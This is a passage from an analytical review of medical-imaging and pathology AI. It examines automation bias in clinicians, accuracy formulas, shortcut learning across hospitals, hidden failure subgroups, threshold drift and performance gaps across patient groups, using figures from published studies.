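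Extra staining per patient with cancer fell by 45% in that trial, but the comparison made a reduction almost inevitable. The control group had the extra stain on every slide, because some laboratories order it in advance to avoid delays. In the AI group, pathologists ordered it for slides that looked benign and otherwise only if they needed it. A laboratory could avoid many of the same stains by adopting this rule without buying software. The reported saving of €1,700 equals 34 stains at €50 each, and the abstract does not subtract the price of the software. Two expert pathologists read all the biopsies, according to the ISRCTN registry, so the result may differ for generalists. ASCO's *The CONFIDENT-P trial* lists Paige among the funders of research at the lead author's institution.

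### When the extra stain helps more than the software

*AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026) directly compared software with extra staining for finding *metastases* in lymph nodes. Metastases are deposits of cancer that have spread from elsewhere, and may consist of only a few cells. Five qualified pathologists and one trainee at Ohio State University read 172 slides three times, two weeks apart. They first used the routine stain alone, then added a coloured map from a Visiopharm program, and finally replaced the map with immunohistochemistry.

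| Reading | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mean seconds per slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine stain | 93.3% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 54.7 |
| Routine stain and AI | 93.3% | 89.1% | 96.1% | 42.1 |
| Routine stain and extra stain | 97.3% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 26.2 |

The average reader made between 11 and 12 mistakes with or without the map, and about five with the extra stain. Vazzano and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the methods, but their test could not have found one with only six readers. The smallest P value it can give for six people is 0.03, which rises to 0.09 after correcting for three comparisons. The individual results are more informative. Readers made between 8 and 20 mistakes each without help and between 4 and 6 with the extra stain, so even the least accurate reader with the stain did better than the most accurate reader without help.

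Some of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the correct answers were based partly on the extra stain, and readers always got it last, after seeing the slides twice. Practice may also explain part of the 23% reduction in reading time with AI. The AI map also helped determine the correct answers and came after a round of practice, yet accuracy did not improve with it. The study of stomach biopsies by Taniyama and colleagues also found almost no change when pathologists used software, although it was too small to rule out a modest gain.

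In prostate pathology, AI software can save money by reducing the number of extra stains that pathologists order. An extra stain provides new information about the tissue, whereas the software analyses the same image the pathologist has already seen. Skipping a stain does patients no harm if it would only have confirmed an obvious diagnosis, but if pathologists skip it because the software agrees with a mistaken first impression, the error goes unnoticed. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents Articulate Pro as evidence of safety, but the study did not follow patients to see whether doctors later found missed cancers.

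A laboratory could test this by taking a random sample of cases that pathologists had reported with AI and without extra staining, applying the stain, and asking specialists to diagnose them without seeing the original report. If the specialists found no missed cancers in 300 such cases, the true rate of missed cancers would very probably be below 1%.

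## How do readers respond when the software is right, and when it is wrong?

When the software and the reader agree, the reader has little reason to change the answer, even if it is wrong. Most of the software's effect on accuracy therefore comes from cases where they disagree. In those cases, some readers abandon a correct answer because of wrong advice, and others keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

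### How advice changes accuracy

Let *u* be the rate at which a reader accepts good advice, counted over the cases where the software is right and the reader alone would be wrong. Let *v* be the rate at which the reader gives way to bad advice, counted over the cases where the reader alone would be right and the software is wrong. Then

aided accuracy = unaided accuracy + u × (share of cases where only the software is right) − v × (share of cases where only the reader is right).

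Suppose a reader working alone is right in 75% of cases, the software is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Then only the software is right in 21.25% of cases (0.85 × 0.25), and only the reader is right in 11.25% (0.75 × 0.15).

| What the reader does | u | v | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Accepts little good advice and more of the bad | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74.8% |
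| Accepts half the good advice and little of the bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 84.5% |
| Always follows the software | 1 | 1 | 85.0% |
| Always knows which answer is right | 1 | 0 | 96.3% |

The same software can thus raise a reader's accuracy by almost ten points or not at all. Even the reader who reaches 84.5% is slightly less accurate than the software alone. A reader who accepts good and bad advice at the same rate can never outperform the software, because doing so requires some ability to tell when it is wrong.

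### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on over-reliance is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

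| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare it with reading aided by correct suggestions instead of unaided reading, so part of each gap is the help that correct suggestions gave. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the results do not carry over directly to practice, since the system was simulated. It was also wrong 30% of the time. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists' figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If the suggestions had been wrong only 2% of the time and the radiologists had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 78%. But they might check such a reliable system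 less carefully.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared cancers. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancer cases less, with fewer fixations and shorter gazes, which may help explain the drop. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents said they changed their answers after seeing AI output sometimes because it had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason.

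Experts may find it easier to reject a false mark than to catch an abnormality the software has missed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on MRI scans of the brain's arteries, some with software marks on harmless variations. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. An expert can check the marked spot and recognise a harmless branch, but has no particular place to check when the software marks nothing. However, the numbers are small, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions despite long experience.

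Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube's team in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Clinicians were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether or not it was labelled as AI.

Pathologists make the same kind of error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 participants, almost all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample has too few tumour cells. The participants worked alone first and, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. The team counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test.

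In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), a participant whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold followed a wrong prediction to the other side. A correct prediction fixed a wrong estimate in 29. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the true percentages on average. The lower average error could mislead a laboratory that uses the estimate to choose a test, because that choice depends on which side of the threshold the estimate falls.

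Half the images in each session had a ten-second countdown. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4, but a rough test on so few cases gives a P value of about 0.2. The evidence is better that participants moved further towards the AI's prediction when short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = 0.017). A countdown on each image is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

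### Twelve harmful errors, three different rates

The 7% in the tumour-cell experiment is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A much larger trial shows how much this choice of denominator matters. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without software, four weeks apart and in random order. The tasks included deciding whether tissue was malignant and where a tumour had started. The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the software, which scored 97.7% alone.

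In 12 readings, a pathologist who had been right without the software adopted its wrong answer.

| Readings counted | Number | Share in which the software caused a new error |
|---|---|---|
| All aided readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings where the software was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| Readings where the software was wrong and the pathologist alone was right | 34 | 35% |

The abstract of such a study could truthfully report any of these figures. The 0.2% is how often the harm occurred in this trial. The 35%, *v* in the formula, measures how readily pathologists gave up a correct answer. That estimate is imprecise because the 120 readings came from only 15 cases that the software got wrong, each read by eight people.

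A fourth rate counts every reading in which the pathologists' final answer matched the software's wrong answer. This happened in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%), but in 81 of those the pathologists had also been wrong without the software. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, defines automation bias as any match with a wrong suggestion. All 93 readings would count under that definition, although the software may have changed nothing in most of them.

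The harm was rare mainly because the software was seldom wrong, and when it was, the pathologists were usually wrong too. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about 100 readings in which only the pathologist was right, instead of 34. The same habits would do more harm with less accurate software. If the software were right 85% of the time and its errors were independent of the pathologists', a *v* of 35% would lower accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the trial.

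Far more often, in 797 readings, the software was right and the pathologist alone had been wrong. The pathologists corrected 473 of these errors, so *u* was 59%. Putting both rates into the formula gives an aided accuracy of 92.0%, close to the observed 91.7%. The difference comes from human inconsistency, which the formula leaves out. In 20 readings, a pathologist who had been right alone made an error even though the software was right, and in four, a pathologist who had been wrong alone got the right answer even though the software was wrong.

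The pathologists made far more errors by keeping their own wrong answers despite correct advice (324) than by adopting wrong answers from the software (12). If they had followed the software every time, they would have made 120 errors on these cases instead of 438.

### Ignoring good advice

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme example. In intussusception, one part of a small child's bowel slides into the next and can block it. Ultrasound is very accurate, but not every hospital can offer it at all hours, so the researchers trained software to detect the condition on abdominal X-rays. Two residents and an experienced children's radiologist read X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition, and read them again with the software six months later.

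| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with software | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The software found 40 of the 49 affected children, and the average radiologist found about 24, so the software could have helped each reader with at least 15 children. With its output on the screen, including heatmaps and scores, the average radiologist found one fewer than before. Yet the same readers had far fewer false alarms, so they had not ignored the software altogether. They seem to have accepted its output when it indicated no disease and rejected it when it indicated disease, a difference that a single value of *u* for all cases would not show.

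Most of the rise in specificity came from the first-year resident, who went from 55.0% to 92.7%. The paper's abstract reports that the radiologists' AUC rose by 15.2 points, from 64.0% to 79.2%. But the three readers gained 14.7, 1.7 and 4.3 points, an average of about 7, and none reached 79.2% with the software. The pooled figure therefore overstates the typical reader's gain. Fewer false alarms also do little to make up for missing half the affected children, because delay can damage the bowel.

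### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

The largest experiment on this question found no average benefit from AI assistance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired radiologists through teleradiology companies and recruited others from a Vietnamese hospital group to read past chest X-rays. The 227 radiologists read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI, a program from 2019, had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the participants.

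When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the reference standard. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, moved their estimates 4% closer to the reference standard. An ideal combination of the two sources would have had an AUC of 0.88, so accuracy could have improved.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. Predictions helped when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and harm those who had been confident, but ordinary inconsistency between readings could produce some of this second pattern. A radiologist who was confidently right on the first reading has little room to improve on the second and may well make a mistake, with or without AI. Sorting cases by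 the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability is the same every time.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 70%, and the AI then puts it at 30%. Because both estimates come from the same image, the AI's lower one should normally make the radiologist less sure. But 30% is also higher than the 10% for an average patient, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will become more sure. The radiologist's odds start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 to 1. Treating the AI's estimate as separate evidence multiplies them by (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9), or 3.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the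 radiologist gives the AI's estimate half that weight (multiplying by the square root of 3.9), the probability still rises, to 82%.

Radiologists who count the same evidence twice can do worse than they would without AI. Giving the software's prediction too little weight could not cause this by itself, since their estimates would move in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the software than to have the radiologist use the software's prediction.

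### Which readers benefit?

Hospitals could give software only to the readers it helps if they could identify those readers in advance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for predictors of benefit among 140 participants in the same experiment. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit. Neither did accuracy without AI, although the estimates are consistent with weaker readers gaining modestly more. The quality of the advice did matter, as inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

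A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases next time by chance alone, which can be mistaken for a benefit from AI. When Yu and colleagues compared each radiologist's unaided error with their improvement on the same cases, they found a strong link between low skill and benefit (P < 0.001). The link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

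In the lung trial, Guo and colleagues called a case hard if the pathologists had often got it wrong without AI, then reported that accuracy on hard cases rose by 19.6 points. Because these cases were selected for their errors on the first reading, some of that rise would have occurred on any second reading, even without AI.

Their comparison by experience is sounder because it does not use the test results to form the groups. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and senior ones 4.4. But the juniors were wrong about 24% of the time without AI and the seniors about 9%, so errors fell by roughly half in each group. The juniors may have gained more because they had more errors to correct, rather than because they used the advice better.

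### Testing the remedies

One possible safeguard is the second read, in which readers answer before seeing the AI's answer. This gives them their own opinion to defend, but it may also make them reluctant to change it. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested the second read with four radiologists who had two to five years' experience of mammography. They also calculated the results that two fixed rules for combining the same readings with the AI's answers would have given.

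| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| Radiologist, after a second read with AI | 70.5% | 86.5% | – |
| AI when the radiologist is unsure, otherwise the radiologist | 70.5% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| Whichever of the two is more suspicious, with some exceptions | 83.9% | 81.5% | 25.8% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% | – |

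The second read raised the radiologists' sensitivity by only about three percentage points, leaving it ten points below the AI's. Giving an answer before seeing the software's does not prevent automation bias either. The Hungarian students who looked for arthritis on knee X-rays answered first and still accepted some of the program's wrong answers. In Articulate Pro, a pathologist delayed ordering a stain because the software's result was still to come.

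Letting the AI decide only when the radiologist was unsure gave the same sensitivity as the second read, with fewer false alarms. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 91.1% specificity to the rule that takes the more suspicious answer, but that rule raised the recall rate by more than a third. The abstract also uses a baseline of 54.8% for unaided sensitivity, which was calculated by treating undecided answers differently and makes the gains look much larger.

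The study does not show that the rule works when radiologists know about it. They might call more cases uncertain if they knew that doing so handed the decision to the software. The team also excluded cases that expert radiologists had called "probably benign", the cases where a working radiologist would most often hesitate.

Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that showing the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw exact probabilities and still did worse when those probabilities were in the middle of the range. The experiment did not include plain yes-or-no outputs, so it cannot show whether they would have been worse.

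Hiding uncertain predictions is another option, but whether it helps depends on the software. In the lung trial, all 15 of the software's wrong answers were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest, so a warning on those cases could have helped pathologists see where to be careful. But even in those cases, the software was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 77.0% for pathologists working alone. Hiding its answers there would have given up a gain of ten points.

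Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable and teaching them how the system reasons. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing accountability when they offered randomly chosen radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the results. All their participants also received training. They learned how the AI had performed in earlier research, studied 50 X-rays with its output and had to answer questions correctly before starting. The two mistakes persisted, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have reduced them.

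The type of training probably also matters. Dratsch's participants began with ten correct suggestions, so they learned to trust a system that would soon make mistakes. Readers might learn when to doubt the software if they saw examples of its typical errors, but none of these experiments compared the two types of training.

### Do readers lose their skill?

Radiologists and pathologists who rely on software for years could become less able to read without it. These experiments can only check for short-term effects. In the lung trial, four pathologists used the software first and read without it at least four weeks later, while the other four began without it. Unaided accuracy was about 84% in the group that had already used the software and 82% in the other. There was no sign of lost skill, but one round of reading with the software is hardly enough to lose any, and the first group had the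 advantage of having already seen the cases.

A better study would test readers without the software before their hospital adopts it and every year afterward, using new cases of similar difficulty, and would give the same tests to readers at a hospital that has not adopted it. Comparing only unaided readings from routine practice could mislead, because after adoption these may come from unusual patients or from days when the system is down.

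Accuracy with the software would be a poor warning sign that a reader's own skill was declining. The reader described at the start of this section accepts half the good advice and a tenth of the bad. If that reader's unaided accuracy fell from 75% to 70%, aided accuracy would fall only from 84.5% to 81.7%, because the software would correct some of the new errors. The full loss would appear only when the reader worked without it.

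## Why does accuracy fall at new hospitals and in some patient groups?

Readers benefit only from software that is accurate on their own patients' images. Developers train a program on images from a limited number of hospitals, and it often does worse when another hospital uses it. Four different problems can cause the drop:

- *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a program learned from and the data it meets in use.
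- A *shortcut* is a clue that accompanied the disease in the training images without being part of it, such as the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.
- A *hidden subtype* is a form of the disease that the program reads badly, behind a good average.
- A *misplaced threshold* produces too many or too few positive calls, even though the program still ranks diseased cases above healthy ones.

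A hospital can reset a threshold without changing the network, but removing a shortcut the network has learned usually means retraining it on better-chosen images.

### New stains, scanners and patients

*From Adults to Children* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols, patient populations and the period of data collection among the sources of shift. In pathology, laboratories also stain tissue differently. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested how much this affects programs that tell apart 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and their look-alikes. They trained seven programs on 835 slides from England's Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital. Six used *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on huge image collections so that they can be adapted to particular tasks with few labelled examples. The seventh, ResNet50, had not been pretrained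 on pathology slides.

The team then tested the programs on 280 more slides from the same hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses. The last column shows whether adding 121 of the multi-institution slides to the training set significantly improved accuracy on the 813 slides.

| Model | Same hospital | 74 institutions | Did the extra slides help? |
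|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | Yes |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | Not significantly |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | Not significantly |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | Not significantly |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | Yes |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | Yes |

Pretraining helped, but even UNI-v2 made more than twice as many errors on the outside slides. Staining may not explain the whole increase, because the outside slides came from different patients, whose cases may have been harder to diagnose if other hospitals had referred them to a specialist centre. Chai and colleagues also had 30 laboratories stain sections of the same 14 tumours, then scanned the sections on three machines. They considered UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN encouragingly robust overall.

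Patients and diseases also change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a program whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The paper considers several possible reasons, including vaccination, the patients' ages and the severity of their disease.

### Mammography software in Japan

Accuracy does not always fall in a new population. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography*, Makita, Murakami and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial program Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 338 patients at a Japanese hospital, 119 of whom had cancer. About 65% had dense breasts, which make mammograms harder to read. When each breast was counted separately, the AUC was 0.897, the sensitivity 78.7% and the specificity 89.8%. An earlier study of a different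 version of the program had found a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 90%. The confidence interval for the sensitivity at the Japanese hospital, 71% to 85%, includes the earlier figure, so there is no sign of a large drop.

The program missed 27 of the 127 cancers, giving them scores below its threshold of 10 out of 100. Ten of the 127 were invisible on the mammogram even to radiologists who knew the pathology and MRI results. Excluding those ten raises the AUC to 0.930 and the sensitivity to 84%, which implies that the program missed about 19 visible cancers. Makita and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of expert radiologists, but the radiologists who reviewed all 338 cases had the pathology and MRI results, so the comparison is biased against the program.

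The test is weak evidence about Japanese screening. The women came from one hospital, more than a third had cancer, and the team counted women as normal only if radiologists had found nothing in either 2019 or 2021. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the population was to the AI, because Lunit is based in Seoul and nobody has published the racial make-up of its training data.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

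*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic study of shortcuts across hospitals. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, and the team's labelling method there also more readily counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. The table shows the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

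| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well it recognised pneumonia, since its AUC was only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

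A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that show left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department, which used a different make of machine, without error. Even software built for a single hospital can therefore learn which ward a patient is on.

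Zech and colleagues then tested whether this shortcut does harm. They assembled training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but all four unequal training sets gave a lower AUC there than the balanced one.

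Early AI models for detecting COVID-19 were an even more extreme case. Their developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

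The team also altered images to see what the models relied on. Swapping the left-or-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive image and raised them about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Neither using simpler networks nor training on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region solved the problem.

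Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut, because some clues also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and a model could use this if sicker patients were X-rayed from a different direction. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) matched patients by how likely the disease had seemed before the X-ray. Models did worse on the matched patients, which suggests that some of their apparent skill came from differences in prior risk.

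Researchers can check a dataset for particular shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect whether image sharpness or contrast alone reveals the diagnosis. The networks found both shortcuts in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can only find the shortcuts it was designed to detect.

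### Do large pretrained models still recognise the hospital?

Foundation models learn from far more varied images than the models above. They turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes it, but the embedding still contains information about where the image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used the embeddings of chest X-rays to identify the scanner's manufacturer (out of 15) with 85.7% accuracy and the institution (out of 37) with 46.6% accuracy. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that models trained on images and reports together can also learn each hospital's reporting habits.

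The evidence is more detailed in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found only one model, Virchow2, whose embeddings were influenced more by the type of cancer than by the hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On their main collection of 20,400 image tiles, whether tissue was cancerous could be predicted from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, and which hospital it came from with 91% to 100%.

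Grisi and colleagues then measured which of the two mattered more. Embeddings of similar images lie close together, so for each tile they compared two distances. One is the distance *a* to the nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and the other is the distance *b* to the nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The tile's margin is

(b − a) ÷ (b + a).

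If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, which means the diagnosis counts for more than the hospital. The median margin ranged from 0.20 in the best models to −0.44 in the worst, and it was positive in 13 of the 20 models. But in every model the hospital counted for more in some tiles, from 9% of tiles in one model to 99% in another.

To see whether this affects diagnosis, the team trained simple classifiers on the embeddings while making the hospital an increasingly reliable clue to the diagnosis. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections when the test images came from the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones. In a separate test on prostate biopsies from two hospitals, four whole-slide models lost 6.5% to 24.5% of their above-chance performance because they relied on the hospital as a clue.

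A model can therefore identify the hospital and still be accurate. Virchow2's embeddings identified the hospital 96% of the time, yet Virchow2 was among the models with the best margins. The danger arises when developers adapt a model using data in which one hospital supplied most of the cancers. These experiments created that imbalance deliberately, so they show how vulnerable the models are, not how often products in use have the problem. Correcting the stain colours may not prevent it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 models in which performance still dropped between hospitals after researchers standardised the stains and adjusted the embeddings.

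### Weak spots behind a good average

A program can also fail on a form of disease that nobody labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a program that detected collapsed lungs on the NIH X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

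About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had been treated with a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients. The program did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The AUCs for the two groups and for all patients are slightly inconsistent, since comparing both groups with the same unaffected patients would give an overall AUC of about 0.91, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the groups.

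A subtype can also be hard to detect because its signs are faint or it is rare. A program for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those classed as cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone). Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the program's misses. The program's overall sensitivity would be lower at a hospital where they made up a larger share of fractures. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (Fathima, Narendran and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for cancer in lymph nodes, from a comparison of two certified tools that were good at finding large metastases but less good at finding small ones.

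Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such weak spots. Specialists can label the subtypes in advance, someone can search the errors for patterns, or an algorithm can group similar images and compare the error rates. Automatic grouping worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subtypes that were already known. Checking only by age, sex or diagnosis can also miss problems with the images themselves, because hospitals do not record every technical property of an image (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026).

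### The same ranking, twice the recalls

Software can also go wrong without getting worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. Suppose a mammography program gives women without cancer an average score of 20 and women with cancer an average of 50. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and the program recalls every woman who scores above 41.7. The first row of the table shows the results for 10,000 women, 60 with cancer, which match the screening example near the start.

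The manufacturer then updates the scanner's image processing, which raises every score by 3.5 points. The women's ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.98, but the number of recalls doubles.

| Scores | Cancers found | False alarms | Women recalled | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 48 | 149 | 197 | 24% |
| 3.5 points higher | 53 | 342 | 395 | 13% |
| 3.5 points lower | 41 | 58 | 99 | 41% |

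Raising the threshold to 45.2 would restore the original results exactly. Staff would probably soon notice that recalls had doubled. A fall in scores is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Fewer women are recalled and a larger share of them have cancer, but seven women whose cancers the program would have caught before the update are not recalled.

The same risk score can correspond to a different actual risk at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model had a moderate AUC of 0.717 on NIH patients, but its predicted probabilities were far off. The slope of its calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk, was 0.047 instead of the ideal 1. Roughly speaking, when the model rated one patient's risk 20 percentage points higher than another's, the true difference was about one point. The team set a new threshold for each test set to keep sensitivity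 at about 95%. A hospital can only do that once it has collected enough cases with confirmed diagnoses. Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold in Britain.

### Which patients does the software miss?

Any of these four problems can make accuracy differ between patient groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the public collection MIMIC-CXR contains too many critically ill patients to represent an ordinary hospital.

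In 2021, a team led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari reported that chest X-ray models trained on large public collections were more likely to label an abnormal X-ray as normal if the patient was Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. This error can leave a sick patient untreated, particularly if the software is also used to set the order in which radiologists read scans.

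Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can infer patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs above 0.9, although radiologists cannot. If disease rates or labels differ by race in the training data, a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut, just as Zech's models used the hospital. The finding does not prove that diagnostic models do this.

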